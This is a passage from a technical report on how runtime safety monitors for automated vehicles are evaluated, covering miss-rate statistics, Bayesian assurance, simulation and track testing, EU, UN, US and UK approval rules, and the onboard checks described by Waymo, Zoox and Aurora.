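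Suppose 1% of driving situations are hard. The controller errs in one hard situation in 20 and one ordinary situation in 2,000, or about one in 1,000 overall. The gate misses half of the dangers in hard situations and 1% of those in ordinary ones. Testers who stage dangers in randomly chosen situations will measure a miss rate of 1.5%. Multiplying that by the controller's error rate gives a joint failure in about one in 67,000 situations. The true rate is about one in 3,900, because half of the controller's errors occur in hard situations and the gate therefore misses 26% of its errors.

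Estimating the covariance would take much the same testing as measuring joint failures directly. Littlewood and Rushby's bound for a gate that may be perfect avoids this by replacing the gate's miss rate with the probability that it has any fault that matters. In full, the bound is

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where P_A is the chance that the controller fails, P_B is the probability that the gate is imperfect, and C covers doubts common to both, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. Their illustration uses 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for P_A and 10⁻² for P_B, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of that comes from C, and making the gate more trustworthy would do nothing to reduce it. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors claim no less than 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults.

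For a gate that watches a continuously running controller, Littlewood and Rushby use failure rates instead and replace C with a term for shared parts such as sensors. If the controller proposes a deadly action once every 1,000 hours, even a 1 in 10,000 probability of imperfection in the gate would use up the whole 10⁻⁷ target, leaving no allowance for failures in those shared parts. They treat 1 in 10,000 as about the best credible figure for simple, thoroughly verified software.

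A learned gate can hardly use this argument, even apart from the errors it makes in tests, because "perfect" here means only that the gate always detects the property its designers specified. How well that property matches real danger varies from case to case, so Littlewood and Rushby count it as reliability, which testers have to measure. In May 1997, for example, a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was in a succession of stalls and really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked exactly as specified and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. Engineers might similarly prove that a learned gate's software computes the network's score correctly, but the main doubt is whether the score matches the real danger.

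Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax perfection to "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that the system would probably never fail in its lifetime. Their example is a nuclear protection system that expects about 100 demands in 50 years, so a failure probability of around one in 10,000 per demand would be enough. A car fleet makes far more demands on its gates. If 100,000 cars each drive 10,000 hours, the controller in the worked example proposes a million deadly actions. To have a 99% chance of missing none of them, the gates need a miss rate of about one in 100 million. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 300 million cases without a miss.

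### Conservative Bayesian inference

The rule of three does not use what the developer knew before the test, but Bayesian inference can. It starts with a "prior", a probability for each possible miss rate, and updates it with the test results. But few people can honestly state a complete prior, and when failures are rare the answer depends heavily on the parts they made up. Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City, University of London developed, needs only one or two beliefs and uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the least favourable result.

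Suppose an assessor is willing to say, before testing, that there is a probability θ that the gate's miss rate is at or below some ambitious goal ε. The claim to support is that the miss rate is no worse than the limit m. After n cases with no misses, the theorem in Zhao and colleagues' 2020 paper gives approximately

confidence ≥ θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−(m − ε)n))

Under the least favourable prior, a good gate only just meets the goal, and a bad gate only just exceeds the limit, where a test is least likely to detect it. If the limit is one failure in 10,000 cases and the goal is one in a million, someone with 90% prior confidence that the gate meets the goal needs about 7,500 failure-free cases to be 95% confident that it meets the limit. With 50% prior confidence, the number is about 30,000, nearly the same as under the rule of three, and with 10% it is about 52,000.

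Zhao and colleagues calculated the evidence needed for whole vehicles. The classical method used by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, requires 275 million miles without a death to show that an automated car kills no more often than US drivers did in 2013 (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles). The conservative Bayesian method requires 69 million miles if the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the car is 100 times safer than those drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is 10% confident. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim that the car is more than 100 times safer, because the assessor stated no belief about anything better.

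If one death occurs during the test and the limit is 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the classical method requires 243 million miles and the conservative method requires 3.9 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. Much of this difference depends on the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. A death is very surprising for a car that safe, so it is strong evidence against the optimistic belief. With a floor of 10⁻¹¹, the same formula gives about 1.6 billion miles.

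The saving therefore depends on the 90% confidence, which Zhao and colleagues suggest could come from backing up the learned driving software with simple safety channels that engineers can verify by conventional means. A learned gate removes much of the basis for that confidence. Its developer might have other grounds for confidence, such as a long record with similar gates. Without them, the developer can justify only a weak prior, and the conservative method then requires more evidence than the rule of three.

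Which assumption is conservative also depends on the claim. Salako and Muhammad derive the worst case for the claim that the system will get through its next batch of demands without failing. If a gate has caught 30,000 dangerous actions in a row, and the assessor began with 90% confidence in a miss rate of one in a million or better, their formula gives at least a 94.5% chance of catching the next 30,000. The worst case here is a gate that misses one in 40,000, which is good enough to get through the first batch fairly often but bad enough to fail in the second. Someone who reused the worst case from the previous claim, a gate that misses just over one in 10,000, would get 96.5%, which understates the chance of a miss by more than a third.

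Evidence from past operation can at least support claims about the near future. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, use such claims to plan how fast a fleet can grow. Safe driving by a small fleet justifies a limited amount of further driving at an accepted risk, and if that is also safe, it justifies more. A growing fleet covers more miles each month, so it reaches each limit sooner. This is a sensible way to contain a risk that nobody can measure in advance, but other road users still bear some of that risk during the early months, and few of them have agreed to it.

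### When a better controller makes the car less safe

A gate's miss rate depends on which errors the controller makes, so it can change when the controller does. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested for this effect in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They trained a neural network controller to drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and saved five versions of it at successive stages of training. The gate was the same for all five versions and contained no learned model. It used a laser scanner, which the controller did not use, to estimate the distance and relative speed of objects ahead, and commanded emergency braking when the car came too close to one.

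They tested each version on 2,400 scenarios, made from 150 routes, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The car first drove each route without the gate until it arrived or crashed. The researchers then replayed the drive with the gate on. They logged its alarms but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car and prevented the dangerous situation. The gate's "coverage" is the share of crashes it prevented. The table compares the second version of the controller with the fifth, which had more training.

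| Traffic | Crashes per km, no gate | Coverage | Crashes per km, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, the fifth controller was safer on its own but the car with the gate was less safe. In the worst case, with twice the vehicles, the controller alone crashed 26% less often but the car with the gate crashed 18% more often. The controller had probably learned to avoid many of the crashes that the gate would have prevented anyway, so a larger share of the remaining ones were too hard for the gate to prevent. Assuming that the coverage measured with the second controller still held for the fifth would have led to a prediction of 0.107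 crashes per kilometre on average, when the real figure was 0.174.

These cars drove very badly, crashing every one to three and a half kilometres without the gate. The study used one training run and one simple gate, and the training did not always have this effect. The fifth version, for example, was safer than the first both with and without the gate. Terrosi and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is. Nobody seems to have replicated it since with a mature controller, so we don't know how often the effect occurs in real vehicles.

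Even so, one clear example is enough to defeat a safety case that assumes the gate's coverage is fixed. The effect occurred even though the gate in this study had its own sensor and shared no training data with the controller. Bishop and colleagues conclude that adding a monitor does not make it easier to demonstrate safety statistically, because nobody can estimate the monitor's effectiveness separately from the particular vehicle.

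### Counting the harm from needless blocks

By design, the gate in the City study could prevent crashes but never cause one, so it was bound to look beneficial. It raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of simulation steps, which at ten steps per second is one every 10 to 25 seconds on average. Braking at each one would have been dangerous on a real road. Terrosi and colleagues note that some automated vehicles have often been rear-ended in road tests after braking hard.

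A gate can wrongly permit an action only when the controller proposes something dangerous, but it can needlessly block one at any time, so even a very low rate of needless blocks can do a lot of harm. If the gate in the worked example checks 100 safe actions an hour and needlessly blocks one in 1,000, it makes one needless block every ten hours. If one in a million of those blocks kills somebody, they alone cause 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which is the whole target. Confirming that no more than one in a million kills would require three million needless blocks without a death, which would take another 30 million hours of driving to collect.

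The gate is still well worth having while the controller proposes a deadly action every 1,000 hours. If the controller improves to one every 20 million hours, the same gate can prevent at most one death every 20 million hours, but it causes one every 10 million. The developer should then relax the gate's threshold or remove the gate.

Evaluations should compare the vehicle with the gate to the vehicle without it. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes a measure of this kind called safety gain, which is negative if the monitor makes the system more dangerous. It also proposes measures of the hazard that remains and the availability lost to the monitor's interventions. Reporting all three is better than reporting a single accuracy figure, because a monitor that keeps the car parked leaves very little hazard but makes the car unavailable.

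### Simulation and its credibility

In a closed-loop simulation, the gate's decisions change what happens next. If it brakes, the simulated car slows and the traffic behind has to react. A replayed recording cannot show this because the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the gate does. Closed-loop simulation is therefore the main way to find out whether a block prevents a crash or causes one. It is also the only practical source of 30,000 dangerous cases.

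The results apply to the simulated world. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that simulation cannot fully reproduce real sensors, vehicle dynamics and traffic, so their collision predictor may work less well on real roads. Terrosi and colleagues had to simplify their simulated laser scanner because a realistic one took too much computing. The gap between simulation and real driving can be large. Li and colleagues' risk network, which was trained in simulation, raised many false alarms on real driving.

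To judge whether a simulator is credible, engineers first check that it solves its equations correctly. They then compare its parts with measurements, such as braking distances on wet asphalt or laser returns from a dark car. The most relevant check is to repeat real tests in the simulator and see whether the gate makes the same decisions at the same moments. These comparisons have to cover the conditions in the safety case, because agreement on dry roads is weak evidence of agreement on snow.

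Suppose engineers stage 200 dangerous situations on a track, repeat them in the simulator, and never find one that the gate catches in simulation but misses in reality. By the rule of three, such disagreements could still occur in up to 1.5% of cases. A perfect score on 30,000 simulated cases then supports an upper bound of about 1.5% on the real miss rate, not 0.01%. Confidence also falls to 90%, because each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong. Closing the gap between 1.5% and 0.01% requires an engineering argument that the simulator is accurate, or harsher than reality in ways that matter to the gate.

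### Fault injection, track tests and silent running

Engineers can also test a gate by fault injection, which means creating faults on purpose. They blank a camera, delay a message or corrupt a steering command, and record whether the gate detects the fault and the fallback works. This shows how the gate responds to a given fault, but not how often the fault occurs, so the measured miss rate depends on the mix of faults the testers choose. For example, a gate might catch 99.9% of camera dropouts but only 80% of cases where the controller misjudges another car's speed. If testers inject equal numbers of both, they will measure a miss rate of about 10%. If 95% of the faults on the road are misjudgements and the rest are dropouts, the true miss rate is about 19%.

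Track tests use real tyres, brakes and sensors, with soft dummies in place of other road users. They are slow and expensive, so they provide little evidence about rare misses. Fifty emergency stops without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 6%. Track tests are much more informative about quantities that vary smoothly, such as stopping distance, because fifty measurements are enough to estimate both the average and the spread. They are therefore well suited to checking the fallback and its timing. They can also supply the real cases that a simulator has to match.

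In silent running, often called shadow mode, the gate runs on vehicles in ordinary traffic and records what it would have blocked, but cannot block anything. This is probably the best way to measure needless blocks, since it uses real sensors and the real mix of weather and traffic, and a false alarm harms nobody. Reviewers still have to decide which blocks would have been needless.

Running a gate silently provides much less evidence about wrong permissions, where the gate allows a dangerous action. Dangerous proposals are still rare, and nobody sees what would have happened if the gate had intervened. If a human drives while both the controller and the gate run silently, the human also keeps the car out of dangerous situations. The controller never has to act in situations created by its own earlier decisions, so its worst proposals may not appear until it takes over.

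### Proving part of the case

Formal proof can reduce the number of tests needed. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a modelled highway car with a neural network controller never collides with nearby cars, however long the trip. No sample of test drives could show that. But the proof applies only to the model, which does not cover failures such as a camera not detecting a nearby car.

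*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines proof and simulation for an emergency braking system that uses the middle reading from three distance sensors. The manufacturer guarantees the radar's accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor is a camera with a learned model and no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, the radar and laser readings are close to the true distance, so the middle reading must be too, whatever the camera's reading is. Vin and colleagues prove this and run simulations only for the other conditions, which gives a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system with the same amount of computing.

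If a proof covered 90% of dangerous cases, the gate in the worked example would be allowed to miss one in 1,000 of the rest, and about 3,000 tests would be enough to show that it met this limit. The developer would also have to show that the proof leaves out only 10% of dangerous cases and that the sensors meet their guarantees. The method helps most where conventional sensors are adequate, but a developer has less need for a learned gate there.

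### Choosing a threshold and testing it on the same data

Even 30,000 good cases can mislead if the developer has already used them to design the gate. Suppose a developer has 300 dangerous cases, raises the risk threshold until the gate misses exactly three, and reports a miss rate of 1%. The chance that the true rate is above 1% is about 65%, because the developer fitted the threshold to random features of that sample. With three misses, the developer can claim with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 2.6%.

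If the developer uses the test cases only to choose a threshold, counting alone can correct for that choice, much as in conformal prediction. If a threshold on a single fixed score gives no misses, the rule of three holds unchanged. But developers usually also compare networks, inputs and the number of alarms in a row that should trigger a block. A gate whose miss rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of no misses on the final test. If a developer tries 20 such gates on the same cases and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one has no misses is 64%. Similar gates make similar errors, which lowers that figure, but it will still be well above 5%.

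The usual remedy is to train the gate on one set of data, choose the threshold and other settings on a second, and test the finished gate once on a third. This is difficult when dangerous cases are scarce. If the gate fails and the developer uses the missed cases to improve it, those cases can no longer serve as an independent test, and the next version must be tested on 30,000 new cases.

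## What do approval rules for driverless vehicles require?

The figure of 30,000 dangerous cases is a statistical estimate, not a legal requirement. Approval covers the whole vehicle and rests largely on the manufacturer's own argument that it is safe enough. Developers have to work out what that implies for the gate.

### Fixed limits and a risk target in the EU

The European Commission's 2022 regulation covers vehicles that drive themselves within a predefined area, along a fixed route between two hubs, or in a car park. It sets fixed limits for some scenarios, including a time-to-collision limit for cut-ins. At speeds up to 60 km/h, for example, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian in plain view crossing at up to 5 km/h, and a cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h. If an obstruction hides the pedestrian or cyclist, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

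Under the regulation, a vehicle falling back to a minimal risk condition should also aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², unless it has a severe failure. From 20 m/s, a car needs 50 metres to stop at that rate, compared with 33 metres at the 6 m/s² assumed for emergency braking, so a gate that relies on the gentler stop has to act sooner.

A manufacturer that uses parameters other than those listed has to support them with data from vehicles in service. A new type of vehicle has no service record, so the manufacturer would presumably have to start with data from an earlier model or another country.

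Fixed limits cover only some situations, so the manufacturer must also define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. It must take into account any accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven manual vehicles, and the state of the art. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that this leaves no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain.

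### How strict is 10⁻⁷?

A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would meet the figure if it killed one person every 2.7 years. Because the figure is set per hour, the number of deaths it allows per kilometre depends on speed. At an average of 50 km/h, it allows two deaths per billion kilometres, less than a third of the US rate in 2013. But a shuttle that averages 15 km/h could kill about as many people per kilometre as US drivers did that year and still meet the figure. The comparison with similar services is therefore important for slow shuttles, which are fairly compared with slow buses.

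A manufacturer can hardly demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour by driving before launch. The EU's small-series scheme limits each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year, a limit the European Commission has lifted only for automated valet parking. If a manufacturer registered all 1,500 vehicles at once and each drove ten hours a day, they would need about five and a half years to cover 30 million hours without a death. In practice, the manufacturer uses the 10⁻⁷ figure as a target for deriving component requirements, such as the gate's maximum miss rate.

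The manufacturer must meet the limit on total risk and also show that risk does not rise in any safety-relevant scenario. Suppose manual vehicles cause six deaths in merges and two in rear-end collisions per 100 million hours, while an automated car with a very cautious gate causes one and four. The car's total of five is lower than the human total of eight and the ten that a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows. It still fails, because the gate's needless blocks lead to twice as many rear-end deaths as manual driving, even though the gate saves lives overall.

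This requirement is stricter when the manufacturer divides the scenarios more finely. A car that would fail if the manufacturer counted merges and rear-end collisions separately could pass if it grouped them as "dense motorway traffic".

The regulation also forbids a vehicle to put the lives of people inside it above those of people outside. A developer who sets a gate's threshold based on the losses caused by each kind of error therefore can't count a pedestrian's death as a smaller loss than a passenger's.

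For valet parking, the 2026 amendment gives more control to the approval authority, which sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path, for instance behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, and the car has to stop. But the manufacturer specifies that object, defined in the amendment as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If the manufacturer specifies a standing child, the basic tests need not include a crawling one. The duty to avoid every collision still applies, and the authority can ask for extra tests, but it would have to think of testing with a crawling child.

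### What a human operator may do

The EU rules allow for an operator on board or at a remote site. The operator can activate or deactivate the system, ask it to stop safely, change the route and help passengers. The operator may also confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes, but only while the vehicle is at a standstill. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator can ask the stationary vehicle to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. The operator may not drive in any of these situations, because the automated system must keep performing the driving task. A remote operator has the same powers where it is safe to use them.

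When a delivery van blocks a narrow street, a driverless car can stop behind it and propose crossing the centre line to get past. A remote operator can then look at the camera images and confirm the manoeuvre. The operator has no power to confirm a merge at 80 km/h, so the car has to use its own checks to decide whether to merge. The operator could still request a stop, but a merge takes a few seconds and the request would probably come too late.

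### Documents, audits and tests

The approval authority starts with the manufacturer's documents, which must list every input to the driving system, its working range and how it affects the vehicle's behaviour. If the design includes a back-up, the manufacturer must explain how the system switches over to it, describe any built-in checks, and define the limits of their effectiveness. Of the regulation's documentation rules, this one comes closest to describing a gate and its fallback. The manufacturer can keep the most sensitive analysis on its premises, where the authority may inspect it.

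The authority makes spot checks rather than repeating the whole analysis. It checks whether the safety argument is logical, whether the vehicle implements it, and whether the validation plan is robust enough. Approval means the authority accepts the remaining risk for entry into service. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the system's lifetime.

A separate audit covers the safety management system, meaning the manufacturer's processes for design, testing, tracking failures, following up incidents and supervising suppliers. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the manufacturer must also show that it carries out regular independent internal audits. Good processes do not prove that a particular gate works, but an auditor may learn more from them about a learned gate than about a fixed one. The development records might show whether the developer tuned the threshold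 on the test cases or labelled near misses as safe, which no test of a finished car can reveal.

Finally, the authority tests the vehicle on a track, checks its behaviour in real traffic, and simulates faults in individual units to see how the system reacts. Simulation can add scenarios that are hard to stage, but it cannot replace the required physical tests. National authorities have needed help to apply these requirements consistently. The European Commission (2025) gives guidance on testing and the operational design domain in the second addendum to an interpretation document first published in 2024.

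### The UN texts of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted two companion texts on automated driving. It needed two because countries cooperate under separate treaties. Parties to a 1958 treaty recognise one another's vehicle approvals, while a 1998 treaty also accommodates countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

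The text under the 1998 agreement is a global technical regulation (GTR), now numbered 26, and does not bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the agreement is expected to begin a national process to incorporate all or part of a new GTR. A country that finds it cannot do so explains why in writing.

The text under the 1958 agreement, draft UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force as of early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the new rules would enter into force in about a month, but the formal treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, of which almost two remain. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the agreement object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when the six months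 end. It will not bind a country that has objected, or one that has given notice that it won't apply the regulation from that date.

GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the GTR's four main requirements in *ADS* (2026). The manufacturer must run a safety management system, validate the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor the vehicles after deployment. According to the site's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that both UN texts rely more on these requirements than on strict tests with pass or fail criteria. The law firm Sidley also notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the GTR sets no single performance figure. The UN texts thus go further than the EU regulation in letting the manufacturer set the numbers.

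The January draft required a safety case that described the system, set out the safety concept and connected claims to evidence through arguments. It also required an independent review of the safety case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US trade association, points out that the draft did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. Authorities would assess the safety case before deployment, audit the management system and check that the simulations were credible. Each country could choose whether to run its own confirmatory tests.

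### A competent and careful driver

The general safety requirement in the January draft was that the system perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". This can be stricter than matching the average driver. Suppose human drivers cause ten deaths per billion kilometres, and drunk, speeding or distracted drivers account for half of the deaths but only a tenth of the distance. The rest cause about 5.6 deaths per billion kilometres. An automated car that causes eight is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than the careful ones. The EU regulation contains both comparisons. Its definition of unreasonable risk refers only to a manually driven vehicle, while its rule on acceptance criteria mentions competent and careful driving.

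Proposed guidance on the UN texts treats the careful driver as a general concept, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept, and the guidance would not rank one approach above another. For example, they could compare the vehicle with a reference driver or assess whether it behaves as a careful driver would.

The same car can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked bus and the automated car brakes within 0.2 seconds but still hits the pedestrian. A reference driver who needs a full second to react would have hit the pedestrian harder, so the car passes that comparison. But a careful driver might have slowed down before reaching the bus, in which case the car fails the behaviour test. A gate that detects only imminent collisions helps with the first test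 but not the second.

The guidance, which is meant to explain the requirements rather than add to them, may change again before countries use it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records a plan for the UN forum to consider the guidance in November 2026 and possibly adopt it in March 2027. A second phase of work should produce final draft amendments to both UN texts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

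### China, the United States and Britain

China's national standard, GB 44721:2026, is mandatory, as the prefix GB indicates. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that the corresponding national regulation builds on the draft GTR but adds more detailed provisions. China evidently considers the UN text too open-ended for its own approval system.

The United States does not generally require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls to find problems afterwards. The existing standards cover equipment such as brakes and windscreen wipers, but not how well an automated system drives. A car with ordinary controls can therefore go on sale without federal officials examining its risk monitor. States have their own rules for testing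 on public roads.

A vehicle that does not meet every standard, for example because it has no steering wheel, needs an exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a process, in use since June 2025, in which the agency attaches operating terms to the exemption and can revise them as the technology develops. A manufacturer might start with slow driving in a small area and later ask for more. This is the nearest US equivalent to approval, but missing equipment triggers it, not doubt about the software.

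On 10 March 2026, NHTSA announced that it had begun work on performance requirements for automated driving, which it expects to lead to one or more federal standards. By law, these standards must be practicable and stated in objective terms, and their tests must also be objective. This favours repeatable tests with a clear pass mark, which could detect a car that regularly fails to stop for a dummy but not one that misses one dangerous merge in 1,000.

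Britain requires driverless vehicles to be authorised under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. A vehicle qualifies if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. It does not count as travelling autonomously if a person is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately if needed, so a manufacturer cannot rely on a human supervisor to compensate for a weak runtime monitor. The Act requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

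### Do the rules treat a learned gate differently?

The EU regulation, the US framework and Britain's Act set no separate standard for a learned gate. The published summaries of the UN texts do not mention one either, and the January draft of the GTR stated that it was technology-neutral. The Chinese representative's short account does not show whether GB 44721:2026 sets one. The EU AI Act leaves detailed vehicle requirements to vehicle law.

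The EU regulation requires manufacturers to document the data processing of any "continuous learning algorithms", meaning software that keeps learning in use. The clause would not cover a gate that was trained once and then frozen, although every uncertainty about its training would remain. A UN paper on artificial intelligence in vehicles, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, rules out such learning on the road for regulated safety systems and treats a retrained system as a new version.

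The same rules can still be harder for a learned gate to satisfy. The EU requires the manufacturer to describe how each input affects the system's behaviour. For a time-to-collision rule, this description takes one line. An engineer could plot how the score from Li and colleagues' 13-input network changes with each input, though the plots would not show every interaction. No comparable description exists for a gate that processes whole camera images. The regulation does not specify how exact the description must be, so one authority might accept a general account of the network while another asks for much more.

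GlobalAutoRegs reports that Britain's representative at the UN has asked for a document on AI in vehicles to describe how authorities would assess the AI. Such a description would not require a separate standard for learned gates, because authorities can apply the same acceptance criterion to every gate and still need to know what evidence to request from a learned one.

### How an assessor could examine a learned gate

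An assessor could start with the EU's fault tests, which feed false output signals into a unit to imitate an internal failure. The assessor could use them to make the controller propose a merge into an occupied space, then check whether the gate blocks it. The assessor could also force the gate to permit everything and see whether anything else in the car stops the merge. If nothing does, every dangerous merge that the gate misses will go ahead.

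However, an artificial proposal may be easier to catch than a real mistake. If the assessor inserts a dangerous merge on a clear day, the gate can easily detect the van, which the controller would normally have detected too. A test is more informative if it recreates conditions in which the controller actually failed, such as low sun. The regulation already requires authorities to check critical scenarios that include objects that are difficult to detect.

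A few dozen tests reveal little about rare misses. A risk monitor that misses one dangerous merge in 100 would pass all 30 of 30 independent tests about 74% of the time. An authority that requires a miss rate of at most one in 10,000 therefore has to rely on the manufacturer's much larger tests.

An approval authority's power to inspect validation plans and results matters more than its own track tests. An assessor could ask for the results of every version tried on the final test data, not just the one that passed, and could rerun a random sample of cases to check that the manufacturer recorded them correctly. The automotive AI standard ISO/PAS 8800 can help organise these questions. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, the standard describes properties of AI systems, mainly machine learning, that can support a safety claim, but does not cover particular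 methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

### Should manufacturers set their own criteria?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports the GTR and the use of safety cases, and wants manufacturers to stay free to choose their methods. But it argues that the careful-driver benchmark has no measurable baseline, and that testing has no end unless someone defines how many scenarios are sufficient. It would prefer objective measures for particular scenarios and, until those exist, would rely on the absence of unreasonable risk. The criticism of the benchmark is fair, but "unreasonable risk" is no easier to measure unless someone sets a figure for it.

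The Alliance also warns that US courts could use a manufacturer's safety documents against it. A good safety case records its own weaknesses, and a manufacturer that expects them to be used in a lawsuit has a reason to leave them out. Confidentiality rules might make manufacturers more candid, but they would also prevent outsiders from checking the safety case.

Critics object that a manufacturer that chooses both the target and the evidence is assessing itself. Leveson's concern about confirmation bias in safety cases applies more strongly here, since the manufacturer may also choose the reference driver and how to divide up scenarios. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that being safer than human drivers on average is not enough, because a vehicle can achieve that while shifting risk onto pedestrians and other vulnerable people.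 The EU's scenario-by-scenario criterion partly addresses Koopman's objection, provided that the scenarios are narrow enough.

There is a reasonable case for letting manufacturers propose their own criterion, because a single number such as the 10⁻⁷ figure can be strict for a fast car and lenient for a slow shuttle, and a manufacturer knows its own vehicle best. These reasons do not justify accepting the proposal without examining it.

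The Alliance believes that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth that the GTR envisages, and it recommends audits and enforcement instead of approval before deployment. If it is right about capacity, reviewing safety cases later does not solve the problem. Auditors would need the same expertise to judge a learned gate, and by then the gate would already be permitting merges on public roads.

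## How do driverless vehicle companies check actions on board?

Driverless taxis already merge on American roads without anyone confirming the manoeuvre. Outsiders learn about the taxis' onboard checks mainly from the companies' blog posts and safety reports, and from investigators' documents when something goes wrong. The companies outline these checks but do not publish how often the checks miss a dangerous action or block a safe one.

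### A separate layer at Waymo and Zoox

Waymo plans its driving with large learned models. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer on the car that checks every proposed trajectory against limits from physics and traffic law. The limits are fixed, but the layer is "AI-based" and draws on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties. The layer therefore seems to use learned judgements to apply fixed limits, though Waymo does not explain which judgements are learned. Waymo calls the layer a "hard backstop" but does not describe what the car does after the layer blocks a trajectory. This matters because braking, pulling over and switching to another path carry very different risks halfway through a merge.

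Waymo also calls the layer independent, but that claim is harder to assess. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single foundation model that generates both the car's trajectories and signals for validating them, and the software on the car mirrors that model's structure. If the validation layer relies on those signals, a van that the model overlooks could be missing from both the plan and the check. Waymo has not published whether the layer has any perception of its own.

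Some of Waymo's rivals use "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that such systems alone could not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour a company with Waymo's head start.

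Zoox is more specific about independence. In its safety case framework, Zoox (2026) describes a collision checker that uses its own perception and algorithms to check whether the main system's trajectory is safe and decide whether to intervene. This removes one source of common-cause failure, although the two systems may still share sensors. Zoox does not explain there how much of the checker is learned or what it does when it intervenes. *Zoox Perception Stack*, an unofficial compilation by kvynlim, lists geometric collision avoidance among the parts that use no machine learning.

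In April 2024, a Zoox test car in San Francisco wrongly predicted a crash and braked unnecessarily hard, and a motorcycle hit it from behind, according to a document published by NHTSA. The document attributes the error to the driving software in general, so the collision checker may not have been involved.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* describes the opposite problem. At more than 40 mph, a Zoox car could predict too confidently that a vehicle slowly pulling out of a driveway would enter its lane. The car might then plan a path based on that prediction and have too little time to respond when the other vehicle stopped. A separate checker helps here only if it does not make the same prediction.

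### Fixed rules inside Aurora's planner

Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, builds much of the check into the planner. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, explains that many times a second the software proposes many trajectories, ranks them and follows the best. It proposes only trajectories that the lorry can physically drive. The ranking comes mostly from a reward R learned from expert drivers. Under the model Aurora uses, the probability that an expert would choose a trajectory is proportional to e^R. If merging behind a van has a reward 2 points higher than merging ahead of it, an expert is about seven times as likely to merge behind as ahead.

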